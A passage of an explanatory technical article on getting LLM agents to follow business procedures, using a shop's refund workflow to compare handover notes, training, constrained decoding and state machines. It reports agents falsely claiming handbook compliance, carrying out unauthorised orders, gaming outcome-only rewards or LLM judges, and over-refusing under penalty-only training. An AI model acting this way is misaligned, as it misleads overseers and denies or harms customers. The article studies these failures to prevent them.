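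The last agent never chose a forbidden action when it received the prohibition in its original form. When the note left an unspecified later agent to handle the approval, 60.8% of runs ended in a forbidden action. After repeated summarising, 97.2% of notes no longer presented the prohibition as binding, and 31.9% of runs ended in a forbidden action. These rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, since the researchers designed the handovers to put pressure on the rule and told the last agent to treat caveats alone as non-binding.

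The researchers repaired 64 damaged notes, which had led to forbidden actions 85.2% of the time, by adding an explicit stop, the missing condition, who can satisfy it, and what to do meanwhile. The rate fell to zero. Most of the improvement came from the explicit stop. In a related test, 81.2% of runs with unrepaired notes ended in a forbidden action. Adding only the missing condition lowered the rate to 73.4%, while adding only the stop lowered it to zero. Instead of "Approval pending", the shop's handover note should therefore read "Do not refund. Supervisor's approval for $240 is missing. The duty supervisor can give it. Until then, keep the case open".

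### Reminders, examples and checklists

Sun and colleagues also provide the best evidence for repeating a rule at the point of use. They left the damaged notes unchanged and told the last agent to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, and a stricter version of the instruction brought them to zero. The shop could similarly have the order lookup return a line such as "Refunds above $200 need `request_approval` first" with every order. The cases in this study were artificial and each had one clear obstacle, so a reminder may help less in a messy conversation.

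The evidence for examples is more mixed. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, GPT-4o followed 81% of the rules it had to infer from examples and 58% of those stated plainly. But these were different rules, so the comparison doesn't show that adding an example to a given rule improves compliance. Examples probably help most for terms that are hard to define, such as consent. The shop could list "Yes, refund the $240" as consent and "fine, whatever" as a reply that requires another question. Numerical examples are riskier because a model may copy them, as the JourneyBench agent did with a credit score of 700 in a tool's description.

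A checklist requires the agent to confirm each step before it pays. Indirect evidence suggests that these confirmations may be unreliable. Panavas and colleagues found that nearly every failed run ended with a confident report that the agent had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. In one case, the handbook required a laboratory result less than six months old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted an insurance request with a result one day too old, without opening the file, and reported that it had acted "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". A checklist is more useful if the agent must fill in each line with something that software can compare with the trace, such as the approval number, instead of a tick.

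### Where better wording stops helping

Some failures in the handbook tests occurred even though the text was clear. One handbook named the only two people who could authorise a dismissal. When a vice-president who was not one of them ordered a dismissal by email, GPT-5.5 carried it out in every run the researchers examined. In one run, it searched for authorisation from the two named people, noted that there was none, and went ahead.

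In another task, expenses above $5,000 needed a manager's approval. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the account that had approved a $7,500 expense and found that it belonged to the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. In its reasoning, it then confused the analyst with the finance controller and cleared the item, even though it had the right rule and all the facts it needed. Higher reasoning settings did not reliably help. Some models improved by two or three points, GPT-5.5 stayed the same and GLM-5.2 got worse.

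A clause that staff interpret differently still needs rewriting. But if staff agree on what a clause requires, and the trace of a failed run shows that the agent had read the rule and had the facts, adding another MUST is unlikely to fix the problem. Even with the rewritten procedures, Kimi K2.5, the best of the four models that Schabert and Peters tested, reached the right answer using at least half the expected tools in only 85.5% of runs. A seven-step refund is easier than many of those tasks, but the shop tolerates only one late refund in 1,000, and careful wording alone is unlikely to make the agent that reliable.

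## Training the model on the procedure

If better wording is not enough, a company can train the model further. To do this, it needs either an open model that it can run itself or a provider that offers training as a service.

### Traces, policy text and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning uses traces of correctly handled cases. The training software adjusts the weights to make each token that the agent produced more probable, given everything before it. Formally, it minimises

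L = −Σ log p(y_t | everything before y_t)

where the sum covers only the agent's own tokens y_t. One example from the headphones case could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | The conversation so far, ending with the result of `lookup_order`: $240, bought 12 days ago |
| Target | A call to `request_approval` with the order number and $240 |

An agent can be trained on records of cases handled by staff, but staff often know things that the agent can't look up. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) checked 8,680 factual claims in replies from a company's support staff. The documents and records available to the agent did not fully support about a quarter of the claims. An agent that imitates such replies learns to state facts it has not checked. Training on traces from a stronger model, filtered for errors, worked better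 than training on the staff replies, even when those replies had been rewritten to remove the unsupported claims.

In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict every token of text about the policy, such as paraphrases of its clauses, questions with answers, and worked scenarios. The aim is to teach it rules it can apply to cases the traces don't cover.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each case several times and software scores the attempts. GRPO, a common method, converts the reward r_i of attempt i into an advantage:

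A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the case.

### A reward for the headphones case

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, defines the reward for a run as

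r = u − λv

where u is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, v is the number of forbidden tool calls, and λ is the penalty for each. The shop could use the same formula but let v count broken steps. The table applies it with λ = 0.5 to Run A, Run B and a Run C, in which the agent refuses the valid request.

| Run | Outcome only | Outcome minus penalties | Penalties only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: follows every step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
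| B: no approval, no consent | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C: refuses the refund | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward covers only the outcome, Run B gets the same reward as Run A, so training makes this false pass more likely too. If it covers only penalties, refusing everyone scores as well as following the procedure. If it covers both, Run A gets the highest reward by a clear margin. The shop can raise λ if it would rather refuse a valid refund than pay an unapproved one.

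*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested training with outcome rewards, penalties for breaking rules, or both on simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks. Agents trained on outcomes alone solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every run. Adding penalties brought violations close to zero while success stayed high, but penalties alone reduced success to zero in every repetition. The paper also recommends a small reward for the required action, such as requesting approval, and a few scripted demonstrations so that the model produces that action at all. It recommends detecting violations with code rather than an LLM judge, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

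Even a combined reward can teach an agent to avoid an action altogether. Yu used the two parts of r to sort an agent's runs into pairs, rather than maximising r directly. Each pair had one compliant, successful run and one run with a forbidden call, and Yu trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the first. In tests that included malicious instructions planted in the data the agent read, the share of runs with a forbidden call fell from 37.2% to 10.3%. Fine-tuning on the compliant successes alone reduced it to 28.8%. But pair training also reduced success on travel tasks that required a write action from 64.3% to zero. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent trained on such pairs made no write actions in 60 runs, yet still passed 31.7% of them.

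Yu concludes that a restricted action must appear in both permitted and forbidden contexts, although even that was not always enough. The shop therefore needs training cases in which the supervisor approves the $240 and others in which the supervisor declines. It should also run its checks on ordinary traces before training, because Yu's rules wrongly forbade some actions the user had requested.

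### Moving the procedure out of the prompt

A company can also train a model to follow a policy that is no longer in its prompt. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the policy with a short identifier, shortening the prompt by up to 97.3%. This saves money and time on every call, especially when the policy runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

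To find out which policies are hard to learn, they generated artificial ones that varied in four kinds of complexity:

- environment: the number of databases
- task: the number of tasks and of values the agent must work out for each
- workflow: how deeply conditions are nested inside other conditions
- query: any special requirements in the user's request

Workflow complexity reduced performance the most. With five tasks and the policy in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 75% with one level of conditions to 6% with three. The number of databases had little effect, and the researchers did not vary the queries systematically.

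A model then sorted the policy's rules by type and wrote suitable training text for each. For factual rules, such as the length of the refund window, it wrote paraphrases and questions with answers. For behavioural rules, such as asking for explicit consent, it wrote demonstrations. For conditional rules, such as the one on approvals above $200, it wrote many worked scenarios, because a model that remembers a condition may still fail to apply it.

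The table compares putting the policy in the prompt with two ways of training it into the model. Both training methods used 30,000 correct traces with written reasoning, and the one in the last column also used continued pretraining.

| Model | Levels of conditions | Policy in the prompt | Fine-tuning | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 7% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 4% | 59% | 90% |
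| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 1% | 52% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 62% | 42% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 53% | 36% | 47% |

Training greatly improved the older model, which could barely use the policy in its prompt. The newer one did slightly worse after training than with the policy in its prompt, so training shortened its prompt but didn't improve adherence. With only 1,000 traces, Qwen3-32B scored 16% at three levels, even with the extra pretraining. Few companies have 30,000 correct traces of one procedure, let alone traces with the reasoning written out.

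The tasks were also simpler than those in customer service, because the agent received the whole request in one message. On τ-bench, adapted in the same way, the agent succeeded on 31 of the 115 retail tasks (27.0%) with the policy in the prompt and 33 (28.7%) after the full training.

### Learning from critics and corrected runs

An outcome score doesn't show which action caused a failure. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses this with a critic, a model trained to judge each action before it takes effect. The researchers first ran an agent five times on each of τ-bench's 500 retail training tasks. Other models labelled every action as valid or faulty and explained why, checking for invented facts, broken rules and wrong tools. The researchers trained the critic on these labels and used it to review a new set of runs as they happened. They then fine-tuned smaller agents on the successful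 runs.

These are the results when the trained agents work without the critic. Their training included no airline tasks.

| Agent | Retail pass^1 | Retail pass^4 | Airline pass^1 | Airline pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before | 7.2% | 6.1% | 32.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B after | 26.1% | 16.5% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B before | 14.1% | 5.2% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-8B after | 30.0% | 14.8% | 9.5% | 6.0% |

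Much of the retail gain comes simply from training on successful runs. Without a critic, this training gave 27.6% on pass^1 and 12.2% on pass^4 for both sizes. The critic mainly improves consistency, and the trained agents still fail most retail tasks.

The critic also helped in live runs. When it reviewed the actions of an untrained Qwen3-32B, average pass^4 rose from 11.5% to 19.5%. With GPT-4.1 as the critic instead, the average fell to 6.0%, because GPT-4.1 flagged so many valid actions that the agent kept revising correct work.

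*Rollout-Time Intervention* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks that give reinforcement learning no signal because every attempt fails. Often the agent made one early mistake, such as trying to use a tool that only the customer could operate. The system gives one copy of the model the evaluation criteria so that it can find and rewrite the harmful step. Another copy rejects any correction that gives away the answer, and a filter removes corrections too unlike the model's usual output. The run then continues from the corrected step, and the model trains on the result.

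On τ-bench's telecom tasks, ordinary GRPO left Qwen3-8B's pass^1 unchanged at 36.8%, while the corrections raised it to 61.4%. Pass^4 was 10.5% with GRPO and 31.6% with the corrections. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, started much higher and gained less. Its pass^1 on airline tasks was 60.5% before training, 75.0% with GRPO and 82.0% with the corrections. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, a much larger model, scored 80.0%.

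Both studies selected or rewarded runs by their outcome, so their gains don't show that the agents follow the process better. Even recipes that score the process may miss false passes. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes one that applies process scores only to failed runs, on the assumption that successful runs already meet every criterion, so Run B would earn full marks.

### Transfer to unseen rules

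Saeidi and colleagues' airline results show that training on one procedure can make an agent worse at another. A shop that trains an agent on refunds should therefore also test it on exchanges and address changes.

Training on one procedure can improve compliance with another when the two are similar. Yu trained an agent on banking and travel tasks and tested it on office tasks with their own rules. The share of runs with a forbidden tool call fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, and most of the improvement involved tools that also appeared in the travel tasks. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) wrote rules on the order and content of tool calls in a formal logic and used the compliance score as a reward. On rule patterns the model had not seen in training, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5, even when some tools had new names.

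Model developers also train models to follow instructions in general. *VerIF* (2025) trained models on five types of constraint, such as length and format, and reports improvements on most types in a separate test, with larger gains on the types in the training data. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) tested models on new constraints and found that most had overfitted to a small set of familiar ones. A high score on a well-known instruction-following test is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow a company's own rules.

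Training on the priority of instructions seems to transfer better. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, trained GPT-5-Mini to follow simple rules that code could check, while another model wrote messages designed to make it break them. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything. Across 16 tests, many unlike the training tasks, the average share of correct responses rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When a user's message conflicted with the developer's instructions, as it would if a customer demanded a refund to another card, the share rose from 83% to 95%. A shop that uses a provider's model can benefit from such training without doing any itself.

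### When the policy changes

Suppose the shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14. If the procedure is in the prompt, someone only has to change one number, but if it is in the weights, the shop needs new traces, another round of training and a full set of tests.

Putting the new rule in the trained model's prompt may not work. Liu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B on their hardest policies, after the full training on 30,000 traces. The model completed 5% of tasks when they replaced the whole policy and 25% when they changed only part of it. The untrained model, which read the policy in its prompt, completed 53%. The trained refund agent might likewise keep paying refunds on day 20 despite the new rule.

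Rules in the weights are also harder to inspect. An auditor can read a prompt to see what the agent was told on a given day, but nobody can look up the refund window in a model's weights. Asking the model for the rules is unreliable too. On questions about the policy, the trained model scored 13 out of 100, compared with 76 for the untrained model with the policy in its prompt. The trained model had scored 59 after fine-tuning on 1,000 traces, so it became worse at stating the rules as it became better at the tasks. A company that must give customers the clause behind a refusal should keep it in a document the agent can quote.

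Training may also weaken other skills, though the effect varies. Liu and colleagues found almost no change in general instruction following. Guo and colleagues found that scores in mathematics and science held up, but the model won 66% instead of 71% of chat quality comparisons against an older model.

### When to fine-tune a small model

The company in Stoianov and colleagues' study avoided most of these problems by training the agent's behaviour and leaving the rules in documents. Its agent answers customers' questions about a referral programme and cannot change any records. The company used reinforcement learning to train the model, Qwen3.6-27B, to make only claims that its sources supported, and penalised it for breaking the response rules. In an early version of the reward, adding a rule penalty cut the share of answers flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules from 26.7% to 17.2%.

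In a nine-day trial with real customers, this agent closed 84.4% of conversations without staff, compared with 85.2% for GPT-5.5. The company chose its own model to control costs and avoid depending on an outside provider. Experts found critical errors in 0.9% of the agent's conversations, compared with 3.1% for a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning. In a later test, the rate of critical errors was 0.7%, which is within the company's limit of 5% but seven times the rate that the shop tolerates for late refunds.

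The case for a small model is stronger when the task is a single decision that recurs thousands of times. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) recommends first developing the behaviour in a large model's prompt, where changes are quick, and then fine-tuning a small model on the large model's recorded decisions. Qwen3-8B, trained on 11,600 of these decisions, reached 91.3% agreement with the recorded decisions at a fraction of the cost. The large model agreed with its own earlier decisions only 72.7% of the time when given the same prompts again. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) cut a prompt from 3,810 tokens to 375 by fine-tuning a model with under a billion parameters.

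Small models have more trouble with open-ended conversation. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a travel-booking procedure gave information as accurately as a large model with the procedure in its prompt, but scored only about 82% as high on handling awkward situations. The refund shop might therefore train a small model to sort complaints by reason for step 7 and leave the conversation to a larger one.

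The training examples must include enough of the rare cases. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that graded transcripts and, on one question, answered "Pass" for all 53 test cases. It scored 90.6% on that question because 48 of the 53 were passes. If a shop trained a model to recognise consent mostly on customers who said yes, the model could get a similar score without ever detecting a missing consent.

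## Restricting the form of the output

Unlike prompting and training, constrained decoding can rule out an output entirely by blocking the tokens that would lead to it. A shop could use this to guarantee that every refund decision is one of three words, but the model could still choose the wrong one.

### From a schema to a mask

A schema is a machine-readable description of the permitted output, usually written in a notation called JSON Schema. It lists the fields, the type of each and sometimes the permitted values. For the refund decision, the shop might define one field, `decision`, with the values `approve`, `deny` and `escalate`.

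Software turns this schema into a finite-state machine, a set of states with the text that may follow each one:

| Text so far | What may follow |
|---|---|
| Nothing | `{"decision": "` |
| `{"decision": "` | `approve`, `deny` or `escalate` |
| `{"decision": "approve` | `"}` |
| `{"decision": "approve"}` | End of the output |

At each step, the software finds the tokens that fit the current state and sets the probability of every other token to zero, which engineers call masking. It then renormalises the rest, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 1 again:

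q(t) = p(t) / Σ_{v in A} p(v) if t is in A, and q(t) = 0 otherwise

where p(t) is the model's probability for token t and A is the set of permitted tokens. The decoder picks a token using q, and the machine moves to its next state.

Suppose the model has reached the point where the decision goes. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Next word | Before masking | After masking |
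|---|---|---|
| `refund` | 45% | 0% |
| `approve` | 30% | 60% |
| `deny` | 10% | 20% |
| `escalate` | 10% | 20% |
| Anything else | 5% | 0% |

The three permitted words had a combined probability of 50%, so masking doubles the probability of each. If the model's vocabulary splits `approve` into `app` and `rove`, the machine has an extra state after `app` that permits only `rove`.

A finite-state machine cannot track brackets nested to arbitrary depth. Tools handle such nesting with a grammar and a pushdown automaton, which is a state machine with a stack that records which brackets are still open. Outlines (Willard and Louf, 2023) compiles schemas into finite-state machines, while XGrammar (Dong et al., 2024) uses pushdown automata.

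XGrammar is faster than Outlines. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) measured both on small models. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and barely slowed generation. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average and 19.5 seconds for the most complex schema. It also slowed generation by 9% to 13% on four of the five models. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Luv Verma (2026) found that a JSON constraint reduced the output of a server handling many requests at once by 5% to 21%.

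A company that rents its model depends on what the provider offers. OpenAI launched schema enforcement in August 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. When Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested four commercial models, OpenAI's could also enforce other formats such as XML, while those from Anthropic and xAI could enforce only JSON. Providers also differ in how strictly they enforce a schema, according to Amit Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*

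Valid JSON can still have the wrong fields, so it's worth checking whether a feature also enforces the company's own schema. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that, on a test of 100 requests, a general JSON grammar beat unconstrained output, and a grammar built from each schema did significantly better still.

Describing the schema in the prompt is a weak substitute for restricting the output. When Amit Verma tried this with nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, 1,126 of 3,997 attempts failed validation. The most common fault was wrapping the JSON in code-block markers. After software removed the markers, only 48% of those outputs passed, and most of the rest had a field that was too long.

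### How masking can distort a choice

A mask checks whether an output can still end in a valid way, but not how likely the model is to end it that way. Suppose the shop's schema also requires a reason. After `approve`, the reason must come from a fixed list, while after `escalate` the model can write anything. The model gives `approve` a probability of 0.6 and `escalate` 0.4. But after `approve`, without the mask, it would pick a listed reason only a tenth of the time and otherwise write something like "customer is very upset".

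| Decision | Probability | Valid continuations | Chosen with masking | Chosen if only valid outputs count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `approve` | 0.6 | 10% | 60% | 13% |
| `escalate` | 0.4 | 100% | 40% | 87% |

Both words can lead to a valid output, so the mask removes neither, and the model approves 60% of the time. The mask restricts the model to the listed reasons only after the model has made this choice.

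The last column shows what would happen if the model wrote complete outputs freely and software discarded the invalid ones. Of every 100 outputs, 6 valid approvals and 40 valid escalations would remain, so approvals would make up 6/46, or 13%. Statisticians call this conditioning on validity. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for both methods and explains that exact conditioning is generally impractical because it requires the total probability of all complete valid outputs. Discarding invalid outputs works in this example because nearly half are valid. With a long output, the model might almost never produce a valid one by chance.

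Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, express the distortion as a formula. For a valid output z,

probability with masking = p(z) / (α_1 × α_2 × … × α_T)

where α_t is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. For approvals, α is 1 at the decision and 0.1 at the reason, so masking multiplies their 0.06 by ten. For escalations, α is 1 at both points, and their 0.4 stays the same.

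Conditioning isn't always better for the shop. If the model was about to give "customer is very upset" as its reason, the approval probably breaks the procedure, and 13% is closer to the right result. But if it was about to write "broken" where the list has "faulty", the approval may be correct, and conditioning would make it less likely only because of the wording. The simplest fix is to put the list in the prompt, which makes the listed reasons more likely and brings the two methods' results closer together.

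More elaborate corrections, which generate several candidates and reweight them or backtrack when the model gets stuck, need extra computation on every call. Tuccio and colleagues instead made the correction during training, by rewarding small Llama models for valid outputs that were both probable and informative enough to reconstruct the input. Scores on three language tasks were an average of 9.8 points higher than with ordinary masking, and the trained models needed no extra computation in use.

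### Does a required format make answers worse?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a format such as JSON. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the cause is the mask or the request for JSON in the prompt, which can change what the model writes even without a mask.

In March 2026, Reddy and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy to the mask. They gave six models 500 competition mathematics problems with a plain prompt, with a prompt that described a JSON schema, and with the schema prompt plus a mask. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. I added a column from their main results, which used a similar prompt but counted a correct answer only if it was also in the required format.

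| Model | Plain prompt | Schema in prompt | Schema in prompt, valid answers only | Schema in prompt and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 |

Describing the schema lowered these models' scores by at most 5 points. Adding the mask caused no further loss when only valid answers counted, but it lowered scores by another 9 to 28 points when correct answers that broke the schema counted too. Without the mask, the models apparently got many of their correct answers by ignoring the schema, perhaps by reasoning in ordinary prose first, which the mask prevented. The mask did reduce valid and correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 91.1% to 86.4%.

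The proposed remedy, draft-conditioned decoding, has the model write an unrestricted draft and then convert it to the schema under a mask. Across six models and four tests, average accuracy rose from 32.9% with ordinary masking to 43.5%. The second pass added 13% to the running time on the 7-billion-parameter model and 36% on the smallest model. Conversion spoiled 16% to 27% of correct drafts and almost never repaired a wrong one.

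A month later, Lee and colleagues found that asking for a format did more harm than the mask. On six open models, the request lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked for JSON. Luv Verma found the opposite pattern on 200 GSM8K problems, where the mask lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. Yet that Llama model scored 55% under a mask in Verma's test and 81% in the GSM8K test by Reddy and colleagues, so a large loss can't be a fixed property of the model.

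### A proof that masking does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested eleven open models and attribute most of the loss to unequal comparisons, in which the constrained and unconstrained models had different prompts or output formats. They also prove that masking cannot reduce accuracy under certain conditions:

1. Fix the prompt x and the reasoning R that the model has already written. Call the correct answer Y*.
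2. Without a mask, the chance of the correct answer is P(Y* | x, R).
3. With a mask that permits Y*, the chance is P(Y* | x, R) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T), where Z_t is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t along the correct answer.
4. No Z_t is greater than 1, so the division cannot lower the chance. If the mask removes any probability along the way, the chance rises.

In the three-word example, if `approve` is correct, its chance rises from 30% to 60%. The earlier distortion doesn't contradict the proof, because if `escalate` is correct, its chance is 40% with or without the mask, whereas conditioning would have raised it.

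The proof assumes that the reasoning stays the same. If the model has to reason inside a JSON field, the mask can change that reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that the result could then be better or worse. This probably happened in the mathematics tests by Reddy and colleagues.

The schema must also permit the correct answer. In Amit Verma's study, identifiers had to begin with a letter, and a GPT-5.6 model proposed `888_7th_avenue` for an entity named after a street address. A shop whose schema requires a card number would have the same problem with an order paid for with a gift card.

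Another limitation, which matters more to a shop than to a researcher, is that the proof treats an unusable output as no better than a wrong one. Suppose the correct decision in the example was `deny`. Masking raises its chance from 10% to 20%, in line with the proof, but it also raises the chance of a wrong approval from 30% to 60%. Without the mask, half the outputs would have been unusable, and software could have retried them or sent the case to staff, whereas with the mask every output looks like a decision.

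In the experiments, masking matched or beat unconstrained output when the prompt and format were the same. Some gains reflect strict grading. Masking raised Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K in JSON from 0% to 86.7%, but almost none of the model's unconstrained outputs could be parsed, and the researchers counted JSON inside a code block as a failure. The gains from restricting the answer's content are more interesting. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. Requiring valid JSON left Llama 3 8B at 53.6%, but requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one case, a model listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the constraint restored the missing letter.

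### Valid form, wrong content

Chavan tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt or calling a function. Without a constraint, the share of each model's outputs that matched the schema ranged from 78.6% (11 of 14) to 100%. When either Outlines or XGrammar constrained the output, the share was 100% for every model. Each rate is based on only 14 outputs, so it is weak evidence of the rate on other tasks.

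Masking fully repaired some errors. Two models had written receipt prices as text, such as `"4.98"`, and the mask forced them to write numbers, which were correct. Masking could not repair a misunderstanding of the task. One request required a web search and an email, but Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call, with or without the constraint. The schema required at least one call, so the search call alone satisfied it. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar, and although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", it got full marks.

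Larger models also produce valid tool calls more often than correct ones. Luv Verma tested tool calls with and without a schema. Without the schema, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced valid calls every time, and about 55% of them were correct. Adding the schema changed neither figure. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

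### Which refund clauses a schema can enforce

A schema can enforce a clause completely only if software can list the permitted values before the model writes. For some steps, the shop can look up the order and then build a new schema for that case.

| Clause | What a schema can guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | The code has six digits | Whether it is the right code |
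| 2. Order | The order belongs to this customer | Whether it is the one the customer means |
| 3. Refund window | The answer is `inside`, `outside` or `unknown` | Whether the model counted correctly |
| 4. Approval | A refund above $200 has an approval number | Whether a supervisor issued it |
| 5. Consent | The answer is `yes`, `no` or `unclear` | Whether the customer meant that |
| 6. Original card | The model can name only the card on the order | Nothing, if the order record is right |
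| 7. Reason | The reason comes from a list | Whether it is the real reason |

Preparation time matters when a system builds a schema for each case. XGrammar takes a few milliseconds, which won't matter, but Outlines would delay every customer by several seconds.

If the schema requires an approval number, the model can't leave the field blank, so an agent without an approval may invent a number in the right format. Having software copy the number from the approval tool's result is safer. Similarly, the shop can remove the card from the refund tool's arguments and have the payment system read it from the order.

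Some rules compare several fields, such as a rule that the refund must equal the sum of the returned items. Amit Verma notes that JSON Schema can't express these rules, so ordinary code has to check them after the model has finished. A schema also covers only one output at a time, so workflow software is needed to ensure that approval came before payment. A schema can't stop a well-formed refund that the procedure forbids either, so a gate has to block it.

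### Designing the schema

For a refund decision, the shop could ask for these fields in this order:

| Field | Permitted content |
|---|---|
| `customer_reply` | The words the customer used |
| `reasoning` | Free text |
| `consent` | `yes`, `no` or `unclear` |
| `decision` | `approve`, `deny` or `escalate` |

The order matters because a model writes from left to right. If `decision` came first, the model would choose before writing any reasoning, and the reasoning could only justify the choice. Lee and colleagues saw a similar problem on logic puzzles. When one model could answer in any format, it began by filling in a table before working through the clues. It did better when a JSON field made it reason first.

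It may be better still to let the model reason outside the JSON and apply the mask only to the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B scored 9.8% on the four-name task when it reasoned inside JSON and 65.2% when it reasoned freely first. For Qwen3.5-9B, the difference was only about four points. Converting the answer in a separate call also works but costs more. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and puzzles, so the benefit for a short refund decision may be smaller.

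The prompt and the schema should use the same labels. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative" but restricted the output to other words, such as "Good" or "Bad". Accuracy was 6 to 9 points lower than when the models could answer with the labels in the prompt.

Finally, each judgement needs a value for unclear cases. Suppose a customer replies "fine, whatever", and the model assigns probabilities of 20% to `yes`, 10% to `no` and 70% to `unclear`. If the schema permits only `yes` and `no`, masking raises `yes` to 67%, and the shop records consent even though the model originally gave `yes` only 20%. With `unclear` available, the agent can ask again or pass the case to staff.

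Models vary in how readily they use such an option. The closest evidence comes from Luv Verma's test of requests for which no available tool was suitable. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 79.0% and Mistral-7B in 46.0%. The shop should therefore test the agent on both unclear replies and clear ones such as "Yes, refund the $240", because an agent that marks clear replies as unclear will send ordinary refunds to staff.

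## Letting software keep the order of steps

A schema can't ensure that approval comes before payment, because that requires tracking completed steps across the whole conversation. In an orchestrated system, ordinary software tracks the steps and decides which comes next, and the model works only within that step.

Companies used software to keep steps in order long before language models. Workflow engines such as Temporal and Airflow track each process's progress and start a task only when its conditions are met. LangGraph, a widely used framework, lets developers arrange calls to a language model in a similar way.

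### The refund as states and transitions

The usual design is a state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a list of permitted transitions between them. Each step of the refund procedure becomes a state, and only one state is current at a time.

| State | What the model does | What the software does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Asks for the code | Code matches: go to 2. Three wrong codes: staff |
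| 2. Order | Works out which order the customer means | Order belongs to the customer: go to 3 |
| 3. Window | Nothing | Day 30 or earlier: go to 4. Later: refuse |
| 4. Approval | Asks the customer to wait | $200 or less, or approved: go to 5. Declined: refuse. No reply in 10 minutes: staff |
| 5. Consent | States the amount and interprets the reply | `yes`: go to 6. `no`: close. `unclear`: ask again |
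| 6. Refund | Nothing | Payment confirmed: go to 7 |
| 7. Reason | Picks a reason from the list | Reason saved: close |

In each state, the software gives the model a short prompt for that step and only the tools the step needs. Run B's $240 payment without approval or consent can't happen here because the software can reach state 6 only through states 4 and 5.

This guarantee covers the order of the steps, but not whether the agent did each one properly. If the software leaves state 1 because the customer's code matched, the identity check has taken place, but if it leaves because the model reported "identity verified", the model can still skip the check. *StateGate* (2026) criticises orchestration frameworks because a permitted transition doesn't show that the agent completed the step. The shop can use facts from its own systems for every transition in the table except those that depend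 on what the customer means, such as consent.

### A customer who changes the request

Suppose the supervisor has approved $240 for the headphones, and the customer then writes, "Actually, I'll keep the headphones. Can I return the lamp?" *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) treats a request as a set of goals, and each change of mind as adding, deleting or replacing a goal. This customer has replaced one. The model has to recognise the change and identify the new order. The software then does the rest:

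1. It keeps the identity check, which doesn't depend on the order.
2. It deletes the window check, the approval and any consent, because they belong to the headphones.
3. It returns to state 2 with the lamp.
4. The lamp cost $190 plus $15 for delivery, so the software asks the supervisor to approve $205.

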